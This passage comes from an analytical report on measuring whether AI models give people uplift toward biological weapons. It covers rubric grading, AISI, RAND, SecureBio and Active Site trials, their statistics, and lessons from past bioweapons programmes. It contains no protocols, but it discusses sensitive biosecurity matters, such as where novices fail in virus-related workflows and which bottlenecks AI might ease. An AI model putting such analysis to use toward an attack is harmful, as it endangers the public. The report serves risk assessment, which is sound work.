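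Like the gated rubric in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, this one can score an answer with one early mistake as low as an answer with many. Pencharz and colleagues therefore also report partial credit, for which the grading model awards one to four points for each requirement the answer meets, wherever that requirement comes in the rubric. They also propose counting the hints, or "nudges", that a model needs before its answer earns full marks.

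These measures can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a rubric has ten levels, with one equally weighted requirement at each:

| Answer | Score out of 10 | Partial credit | Nudges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only the second requirement | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| Meets only the first five requirements | 5 | 50% | 5 |

AISI would call only the second row's answer feasible, but the first row's answer needs just one correction to earn full marks. Counting hints shows how far a failed answer is from working, which RAND's judges could not express in a single grade. But each hint adds one to the count, however hard it would be to get. The hints would also come from a model that can see the rubric, and an attacker has no such help.

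Pencharz and colleagues also suggest splitting a task into sub-tasks, each with its own rubric, because a grader that stops at an early failure gives no information about the later steps. They would then multiply the chances of success on the sub-tasks to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. But if each sub-task starts from a correct earlier result, this estimate leaves out mistakes the model would have carried forward.

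### Whether a model can grade the answers

AISI's published example is a harmless task in plant genetics. The grading model rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then used the same rubric to regrade a few of the answers that had passed, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them, commonly because the answer described one component in general terms where the rubric required a specific name. The grading model had often accepted these general descriptions.

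This is a serious warning about automated grading, but the sample was small. AISI usually rechecks five passing answers per task. If the experts lowered the scores of four out of five, the true share of passing answers they would mark down could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. AISI also did not report how many of the lowered scores fell below 5. Pencharz and colleagues wondered whether naming the component would affect anyone's chance of success. If it would not, the problem was in the rubric rather than the grading model.

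They also say that the grading model can mark down a valid method the specialists did not foresee or give credit for something the answer does not contain, and that it cannot check facts.

Persaud and colleagues at RAND were more favourable about their own automated grader, which marked laboratory instructions from 11 models. In preliminary checks, it performed as well as human experts using the same rubrics. The highest scores went to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both older models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. RAND wants a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy and mentions the sequence of steps as one difficulty in designing rubrics. Instructions that contain every correct step can still fail if the steps are in the wrong order.

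Even perfect agreement between automated and human graders would show only that they apply the rubric the same way, not that highly rated instructions work in a laboratory.

In an uplift trial, a lenient grader can hide much of a real gain. Suppose 5% of the internet group's procedures and 20% of the AI group's would work, and the grader passes all of these plus a fifth of the rest. The pass rates would be 24% and 36%, so a fourfold gain would look like a 1.5-fold one.

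A grader that favours the style of language models can instead make AI seem to help when it doesn't. If 5% of the procedures in each group would work, and the grader passes all of these but also 10% of the internet group's failures and 30% of the AI group's, the pass rates are 14.5% and 33.5%. AI would seem to have more than doubled the success rate.

### AISI's trial of written procedures

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarises two years of testing, mostly on models working alone. In late 2024, models first produced procedures that met AISI's standard for feasibility. AISI then confirmed in a laboratory that selected procedures were feasible, but did not report how many it tried, how many worked or who carried them out. The results therefore show that a model's procedure can work, but not how often. If experienced scientists did the laboratory work, they might have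 filled gaps that would stop a novice.

AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write procedures for one virology task. Their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of success rates is smaller. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible procedure, the result implies that 34% of the AI group did, or 3.4 times the rate. If half of the internet group did, it implies 82% with AI, or about 1.6 times the rate. AISI did not publish the success rate of either group.

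AISI also did not publish the number of participants, but the interval gives some idea of the trial's size. If it is a 95% interval from a simple comparison of equal groups, with one procedure per person, each group had at least 130 people, which would make the trial far larger than RAND's or Anthropic's. On the same assumptions, each group wrote at least 15 feasible procedures, so the trial avoided a floor effect. AISI could have recruited fewer people if each wrote several procedures.

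AISI scored each procedure as a whole, counting it as feasible only if it contained every essential component, and still found a clear gain. Whole-task scoring is much less likely to miss help when the task is short enough for some people to complete without AI. The result covers only written procedures for one part of the pathway. AISI did not specify whether a model or a person graded the participants' procedures, which matters because of the bias described above.

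### AISI's other tests

To test troubleshooting, AISI wrote open-ended questions about common problems in experiments and had a panel of models grade the answers. Human experts scored 44% on biology and 38% on chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms, which would mean about 83% on the biology questions.

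AISI also tested models' advice on photographs of problems that a novice might meet while following a procedure. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models first overtook them in mid-2025. The questions resemble real requests for help more closely than most written tests do. However, AISI supplied the photograph and the question, while a novice would have to notice that something was wrong and decide what to photograph.

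The models did less well on a computer-based design task, which required them to find several pieces of genetic sequence and assemble them into a complete design. They could retrieve the pieces even when AISI described the goal broadly, without naming the pieces or where to find them. But they struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they put the pieces in the wrong order. AISI would have missed how much of the searching the models could already do if it had graded only the finished designs, and they would have looked close to mastering the task if it had tested only retrieval.

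AISI has also run laboratory studies with people, but its report gives only a two-sentence summary. According to the summary, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI did not publish the number of participants, their success rates or a comparison with people who had no model, so the summary does not establish uplift. The link between model use and success may exist because more motivated people both used the model more and worked harder in the laboratory.

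AISI built a newer test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, described in AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). It tests whether AI agents can recreate specialised biological software when its developers have published only part of the information about it. Some developers withhold details to prevent misuse, and an agent that could fill them in would weaken that protection. The agents work alone, so the test does not measure uplift.

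AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. According to AISI, the two institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 examined cyber capabilities, so it provides no evidence about biological uplift.

### The trial by Scale AI and SecureBio

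Zhang and colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, measured uplift with the kind of questions that developers normally have models answer on their own. The trial included 57 novices in two groups. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered questions from six sets over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computer-based task each, with or without AI.

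The headline result, 4.16 times the accuracy, appears to be an odds ratio, and Zhang and colleagues label its interval that way. They estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large increase, at roughly three and a half-fold.

The average hides considerable variation:

| Task set | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
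| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One computer-based task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The third row comes from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks designed for AI agents. The tasks cover computer-based work that previously required experienced biologists. The row's 61-point gain is the largest in the trial but also one of the least certain, because the 47 technical participants were spread over about four tasks and two conditions, leaving roughly six people in each group.

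AI helped participants on all of the eight sets except Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI didn't help there because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had to interpret information but not find it. If so, AI may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding information, and it would help people less if they already had the right documents.

But the researchers think error correction may explain the improvement better than information gathering does. In their analysis of participants' written responses, access to AI increased the correction of major errors by an estimated 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 67). The virology task cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

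### How all-or-nothing questions magnify a gain

Several of the question sets use all-or-nothing marking. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if the person or model picks all the true statements and no others. This marking works like an all-steps endpoint on a smaller scale and magnifies gains in the same way.

If every question had five statements, and people judged each one independently with the same chance of being right, the internet group's 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test would correspond to a 55% chance of judging a single statement correctly, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The AI group's 27.7% would correspond to 77%. A 1.4-fold improvement on single statements would therefore produce a 5.4-fold improvement in the test score.

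The larger figure is the better guide if a person needs the whole answer to be right, and the smaller one is better if each correct statement is useful by itself. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. The AI group's answers needed fewer changes on every set with this format, so the improvement doesn't depend on all-or-nothing marking.

### Comparisons with experts and with models alone

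Experts had taken four of the eight sets using the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three of those four. The novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

These comparisons show that a novice with AI and enough time can answer some difficult questions that experts working quickly without AI get wrong, but not that AI turns novices into experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas Zhang and colleagues say the novices had ample time. The experts would probably also have scored higher with AI.

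Models working alone often did better than the people using them. They scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research questions, compared with 25.3% and 42.2% for novices with AI. A person who learned when to rely on the model could close the gap even if the model didn't improve, so the novices' scores aren't an upper limit on what people can achieve with it.

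Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that people add particular value on open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this exam early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online. The models alone had no web access in this comparison, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from finding the questions.

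The trial has other limitations. Ten people supplied all the human answers on the six question sets, so the results depend heavily on their particular skills. Some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, and might have gained more from AI than an ordinary novice would. The researchers alternated the ten people's access to AI by a fixed rule instead of randomising it, although comparing each person with and without AI removes much of the effect of differences in ability.

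### Two tests of troubleshooting

SecureBio developed the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether someone can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment and what to do next. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. Individual experts averaged 22% on the portions they took.

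The novices scored 28% using models from 2025, while the scores of 55% to 61% came from newer models, so it would be misleading to attribute the difference to poor use of AI. These scores don't show how well novices would do with the newer models.

ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, tests the closely related skill of correcting laboratory procedures. Each question presents a procedure with a deliberate error, and the person or model has to find the change that would fix it. The original test is multiple choice, but OpenAI uses a harder version that requires a written answer. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 44% on this version, below an expert baseline of 54%.

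AISI, by contrast, had found by late 2025 that every frontier model it tested beat experts at troubleshooting. The results can differ because the questions, experts and marking differ. In ProtocolQA, the mistake is in the written procedure, whereas a laboratory experiment can also fail because someone carried out a correct procedure badly. A model could be good at finding one kind of mistake and poor at finding the other, so beating experts on one test doesn't show that models troubleshoot better than experts in general.

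Both tests also lack a direct link to the pathway. A question may be hard for experts because it concerns an obscure detail that few projects depend on. Pencharz and colleagues criticize short-answer tests in general because specialists invent the questions and it is unclear whether real users would need the answers to get past a bottleneck. A model's score could rise from 40% to 60% through improvement only on questions whose answers few projects need.

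### What tests of single skills can and cannot show

Researchers can repeat a test on every new model and compare the results directly. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model, which would be impractical with human participants. Such tests are also sensitive. About 320 questions per model, roughly the length of the Virology Capabilities Test, are enough to detect an improvement from 50% to 61% correct at a two-sided 5% significance level with 80% power. A model can answer them quickly, while a human trial with that much power might need hundreds of people in each group.

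This precision applies to the model's score on those questions, not to uplift. Asking the same ten novices more questions gives a better estimate of how those ten perform, but does little to show how much other novices would gain. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026), who studies biosecurity at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that readers ask what an evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. A model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test supports a claim about how well the model answers troubleshooting questions, but not about uplift or the chance of an attack.

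Test takers are also given a well-formed question, which is often the hardest thing for a beginner to produce. Someone whose experiment has failed may not know which observations matter, or may not realise that it has failed. Zhang and colleagues' participants often could not tell when their answers were wrong. When people with AI were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it. A confident wrong answer loses one mark in a test, but in a longer project the person would build the next step on it. If someone needed two such answers in a row and each had an independent 45% chance of being right, both would be right only about 20% of the time.

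OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, from November 2026, includes tests that come closer to measuring these missing skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis, which could help researchers decide what to investigate. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot recall the answers. With so few results, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

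For the same system card, the outside group Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could complete on its own. The model had to design changes to three harmless organisms and then plan how to check its initial findings. Unlike separate questions, this kind of test can show whether a model carries its work from one step to the next. But a simulation includes only the difficulties its designers thought of, and the test had no human user, so it could not measure how much the model improves a person's performance.

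Physical work is the largest omission from these tests. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that written tasks involve no trial and error, and they doubt that these can predict how well people would do in a laboratory. Good test scores also did not guarantee good advice in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models frequently misled the novices in Active Site's trial.

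## Laboratory trials that record progress step by step

Active Site's trial is the most direct comparison of the two scoring methods so far, because Hong and colleagues applied both to the same people's physical work. People with AI did no better on the whole workflow than people with only the internet, though slightly more of them succeeded at most individual steps. The step results are weaker evidence than they first appear, but the whole-workflow result was too imprecise to show that AI didn't help.

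### The tasks

The five tasks used low-risk materials to represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three were the core tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), DNA assembly, and production of a harmless virus. The last was measuring genetic material.

About four in five participants were undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and had to choose their own equipment and materials from a list that included irrelevant items. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the 39-day trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so participants relied mostly on older models.

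Hong and colleagues set two pass marks for each task, success and an easier "milestone" for partial progress. In cell culture, for example, participants reached the milestone by keeping cells healthy through one round of growth and succeeded by doing so three times in a row. The main outcome counted only people who succeeded at all three core tasks. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to final success.

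### The whole workflow

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The p-value was 0.759, so if AI had no effect, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

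If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, also warns that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

A floor effect weakened the main test, because far fewer people finished than the researchers' pilot simulations had predicted:

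| Task | Expected, internet | Expected, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The simulated results for the internet group were close to the real ones in cell culture but more than three times too high in the other two core tasks. The simulations also predicted that AI would help most with DNA assembly, the only task on which the AI group did worse than the internet group.

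Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, predicting 8% and 16%.

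The trial is much stronger evidence against the forecast success rates than against the forecast uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, well below the forecast 27%. But the forecast rise from 12% to 27% is a 2.25-fold increase, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. Hong and colleagues showed that few novices could do this work in eight weeks, with or without AI, but they could not rule out that AI doubles the number who can.

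### Results for each task

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant:

| Task | Success, internet | Success, AI | Milestone, internet | Milestone, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquid | 78% | 82% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 64% | 75% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
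| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |

Cell culture came closest to statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% with AI and 62% without it, and the p-value fell to 0.025. The ratio of the two groups' success rates hardly changed, rising from 1.25 to 1.28.

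Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each task a separate skill. That is reasonable for someone who wanted to know about cell culture from the start, but less so for someone who picks it out because it had the best result. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would require a p-value below 0.0125, which neither cell culture result meets.

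The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (p = 0.02). The average time to success was 33 days with AI and 39 without, counting people who never succeeded as having taken the whole 53-day period. Those who succeeded typically needed three attempts with AI and four without. Such help might save only time for an attacker with no deadline, but in an eight-week trial a faster start also leaves more time for later tasks. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed on the other three tasks that followed the warm-up.

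Active Site says that success rates on single tasks were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect. This is true of cell culture, but success rates on the next three tasks were between 7% and 18%. A one-sided 5% test with 80% power would need about 160 people per group to detect the difference in cell culture and about 390 to detect the difference in virus production. The trial was therefore too small to detect differences on single tasks as well as on the whole workflow.

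### Why the task gains did not produce more finishers

The trial also tests the product model. If the three core tasks were independent, multiplying their success rates would give completion rates of 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, a 1.6-fold uplift. The actual rates were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the AI group, so the model's predictions were far too low and wrongly showed the AI group finishing more often.

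It predicted too few because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. The trial's rules strengthened this link by requiring participants to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus also completed the other two core tasks, compared with four of 14 in the AI group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it shows how a group can have more successes on one task without having more people complete all three.

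### Progress through 22 steps

The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's plain-language account counts 16 of 17 steps.)

Hong and colleagues summarised each task with an ordinal regression, a statistical model for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. They recorded the furthest step each person reached, and the model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting at least that far by the same factor, k, at every step:

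odds of reaching a step with AI = k × odds of reaching it with the internet alone

Suppose 50% of the internet group reaches an early step and 10% reaches a late one. If k is 1.5, 60% of the AI group will reach the early step and 14% the late one. The model uses progress data from everyone, including people who never finished, so it loses less information to the floor effect.

For each task, the researchers calculated the posterior probability that k is above 1, which is the probability, given the data and the model's assumptions, that AI helped people get further. It ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. With weak starting assumptions like theirs, 81% and 96% correspond roughly to one-sided p-values of 0.19 and 0.04. None of the four results would be significant after a correction for four tasks, which would take a probability of almost 99%.

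The count of 21 out of 22 also overstates the evidence, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that is ahead early tends to stay ahead. If the steps were independent and AI had no effect, the AI group would lead on at least 21 of them about once in 180,000 trials. If AI had no effect but the group that led on the first step of a task also led on the rest of it, the AI group would lead on every step about once in 16 trials. The same people did all four tasks, which makes leading on every step by chance even more likely.

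Eight of the 22 steps could be passed without doing anything correctly. Four are participants' own reports that they had started a task, three are requests for materials, whether right or wrong, and one is an attempt at cell culture, whether or not it succeeded. Starting sooner may be a real benefit. But participants knew whether they had AI, and those who did may have been more confident about starting, an effect that blind grading of laboratory samples cannot remove.

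The results also depend on where researchers draw the line between steps. Hong and colleagues had registered a virus production milestone in advance, and 13% of each group reached it. In the 22-step analysis, they used a lower threshold for the same measurement, and the AI group was ahead. They may have had a good reason to change it, because 14 people in the AI group succeeded at the task while only ten reached its milestone, so people could succeed without reaching it. Even so, a step chosen after the trial is weaker evidence than one chosen before it.

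A single factor for each task can also hide a reversal between steps. In DNA assembly, the AI group led until the final step and then fell behind. The model combines these results into one overall advantage, although final success matters most to an attacker.

### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues pooled the successes and failures from all five tasks in one model. The model estimates a separate effect of AI on each task but pulls these estimates towards their average, so an extreme result based on a few successes has less influence.

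In the model, AI made success on a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. AI probably helped somewhat, but it may not have helped at all, and it is unlikely to have multiplied the chance of success by much more than 2.5.

For completing all three core tasks, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), even though fewer people in the AI group completed them. The estimate was positive because the model drew on data from the tasks on which more people succeeded. This is reasonable if AI has similar effects on different tasks, but if AI helps with cell culture and hinders DNA assembly, the average is wrong for both. The researchers tried four versions of the model and got similar pooled estimates, but the estimates for individual tasks varied.

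### Did the step scores reveal hidden help?

Hong and colleagues say that their step-by-step measures revealed effects of AI that pass-or-fail scoring missed, and they offer the method as a template for later trials. They are right that the steps contain information that the main outcome discards. Only nine of the 153 participants completed every step, and the main outcome counts the other 144 the same, whether they gave up in the first week or failed at the last step.

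It is less clear that the step measures revealed a real effect, because the step and pooled models were exploratory and their results are compatible with no benefit. The clearest evidence of help is for cell culture, where a simple success rate and a measure of time show the benefit without the step measures. Participants also chose which tasks to attempt, so the comparison at late steps includes only a selected group. The trial gives researchers a good reason to use progress through the steps as the main outcome of a new trial, with the steps and thresholds fixed in advance.

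Even if the effect on the steps had been larger, much of the pathway would still be untested. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, especially DNA assembly. Participants received ready-made DNA for virus production instead of using what they had assembled. In a real project, a mistake in the DNA would spoil the virus, but here the two tasks could succeed or fail separately. Even the all-steps endpoint therefore counted separate successes and did not test one connected workflow.

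### A step with the wrong pass mark

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, later used the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had gone wrong in DNA assembly. In the original scoring, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. This suggested that most people knew what to use but lacked the practical skill to do the work.

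However, many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues rescored this step according to what people used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the wrong method, so only 29 had reached the practical work with a plan that could succeed. The success rate at that stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

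The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But the rescoring attributes much of the failure to a decision people made at a computer rather than to their laboratory work. This changes what the trial suggests about future risk, since better models can correct wrong advice more easily than they can supply manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Nobody yet knows how much the corrected advice would improve novices' results in a laboratory.

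A step score can therefore point to the wrong bottleneck if its pass mark doesn't match what the next step requires. The rescoring also makes the AI group's lead at this step uncertain, since it depends on how many people in the internet group made the same mistake.

### How people used the models

The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day. They first requested DNA assembly materials sooner than the internet group did, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, even under the original scoring.

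People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

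Some participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong in an experiment. However, the number of pictures people in the AI group uploaded did not predict their success at cell culture, so there is no direct evidence that more uploads would have helped. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate what practised users could achieve. He adds that the gap between the trial and written tests has other possible explanations, and that researchers do not yet know whether trials overstate or understate the real effect.

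### The Los Alamos pilot

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had already tried day-by-day scoring on a much smaller scale. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes their pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The three-day task involved getting harmless bacteria to make a protein.

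On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all three days. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the totals were four people with AI and three without it. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for only three people with AI and two without it.

Over both attempts, participants failed once on day one, eight times on day two and never on day three. A count of finishers would not have shown that day two was where most failures occurred. Three of the four people in the internet group who reached day two on their first attempt failed it, compared with two of five in the AI group. These numbers are far too small to show that AI caused the difference.

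Specialists also helped participants who got stuck. This let the researchers observe more of the task, but it raised the chance of success in both groups, so the results do not show what novices can do with the internet or AI alone.

In the Los Alamos pilot, each day's work depended on the previous day's. The researchers recommend dividing future tasks into independent segments, so that people can attempt each one even if they failed the one before. This would avoid the selection problem at late steps but, like OpenAI's separate tasks, could not show whether people carry mistakes from one stage to the next.

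They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. This works well if AI makes an otherwise impossible task possible. In a trial the size of Active Site's, the difference would be statistically significant if five people finished with AI and none finished without it. But if AI helps only modestly, almost nobody in either group would finish (a floor effect), and most of the evidence would have to come from the segments.

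While designing the study, the researchers directly observed a problem that no score would have explained. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Laboratory studies by Anthropic and OpenAI

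Anthropic has also run a small laboratory study. Hong and colleagues list it among the few earlier hands-on studies, which they describe as pilots with ten people or fewer, short, or both. Studies with so few people can reveal problems with a design, but they can detect only very large effects. With five people in each group, even four successes with AI and one without it would not be a statistically significant difference.

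OpenAI's laboratory work from December 2025 measured whether a model could improve an existing laboratory procedure, not whether access to the model made people better at laboratory work. A better procedure can help people who never use the model. If someone publishes it online, the internet group in an uplift trial can use it too, and the measured uplift may fall even though everyone has become more capable.

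A later OpenAI project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had a similar aim. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports that GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments, which a robotic laboratory carried out. The cost of making a harmless protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698. Scientists chose the goal and the limits within which the model worked. The largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools. The team improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so it is unclear how much of that improvement was due to the model.

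OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. These tasks may be closer to the problems novices face than polished examples from scientific papers are. But they test AI agents working without a person, so the scores don't measure uplift.

### Newer models and experienced participants

No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much 2026 models help people, or how much any model helps trained biologists with practical work. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Righetti suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money,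 and notes that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to finish if Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, a trial of the same size would probably again find no significant difference on the all-steps endpoint. It would be large enough to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a larger effect. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 66 people per group if 6.6% of the internet group finished.

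Trained biologists might gain more from a model than novices do, as they may have in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, or they might gain less because they already know much of what it can tell them. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. He recommends starting to pilot such trials now.

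## When help on one step changes the chance of an attack

The same gain on one step can barely change one attacker's chance of success and greatly raise another's, depending on how well each can do the other steps and combine them. Scholars of past weapons programmes tend to think that attempts fail in this remaining work, so they distrust tests of single steps. Others reply that some people already have nearly everything they need, and that help with one missing skill could be enough for them.

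### Where past programmes failed

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, has argued for judging the whole pathway. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the chapter on the American programme is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure", and the one on the Soviet programme "failed integration". She interviewed former scientists from both programmes and studied archives on state and terrorist efforts. She found that programmes rarely achieved the results their backers expected, however much they spent.

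Her earlier article with the same main title, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), attributes much of this to how programmes organised and managed their work. Having the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. Secrecy made things worse because people in a covert programme cannot share knowledge freely. The smaller programmes of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran into the same obstacles as the large ones.

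One of her main examples in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a weapon that a Soviet institute in Russia designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received extensive written instructions and samples, but it took five years to achieve production. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the result differed from the original. Graders in a written-plan trial would presumably have given those instructions high marks, since they came from people who had already made the weapon.

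The example also partly supports the other side. The plant had trained staff, equipment and state backing, and much of what it lacked was the designers' know-how. Supplying that know-how helped the plant, but it would have been useless to someone without one.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that each stage requires different skills and can spoil the material in new ways, so a project can fail as it moves from one stage to the next. She thinks most assessments look only at the earliest part, the design of an agent. She wants analysts to ask which stage a technology helps with, whether the help carries over to other stages, and what complications it brings. New tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve, according to a summary of her views by George Mason University (2024). A small example is the chatbot that told the Los Alamos volunteers to press a button that did not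 exist.

Step scoring works especially badly when a failure has several causes. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI describes an attack by Aum Shinrikyo that harmed no one. The cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, but it had made mistakes at several points. If each of three errors would have made an attack fail on its own, fixing only one would not change the outcome. In a comment under the essay, a reader who reports having worked with DNA counters that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that more methodical attackers have done better.

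Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, reaches a similar view from studies of laboratory science. She contrasts two models of how biotechnology spreads in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013), published in a CIA journal. In the "biotech revolution" model, techniques steadily become cheaper, easier and more widely available. In the "biotech evolution" model, which she prefers, progress is slow and uneven because it depends on skills, institutions and local conditions. Research behind that model found that new biotechnologies typically took 35 years to become useful.

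Vogel acknowledges that this figure comes from commercial products. It also measures how long a new technique takes to mature, which is a poor guide to how long someone would need to misuse a mature one.

### From information to an attack

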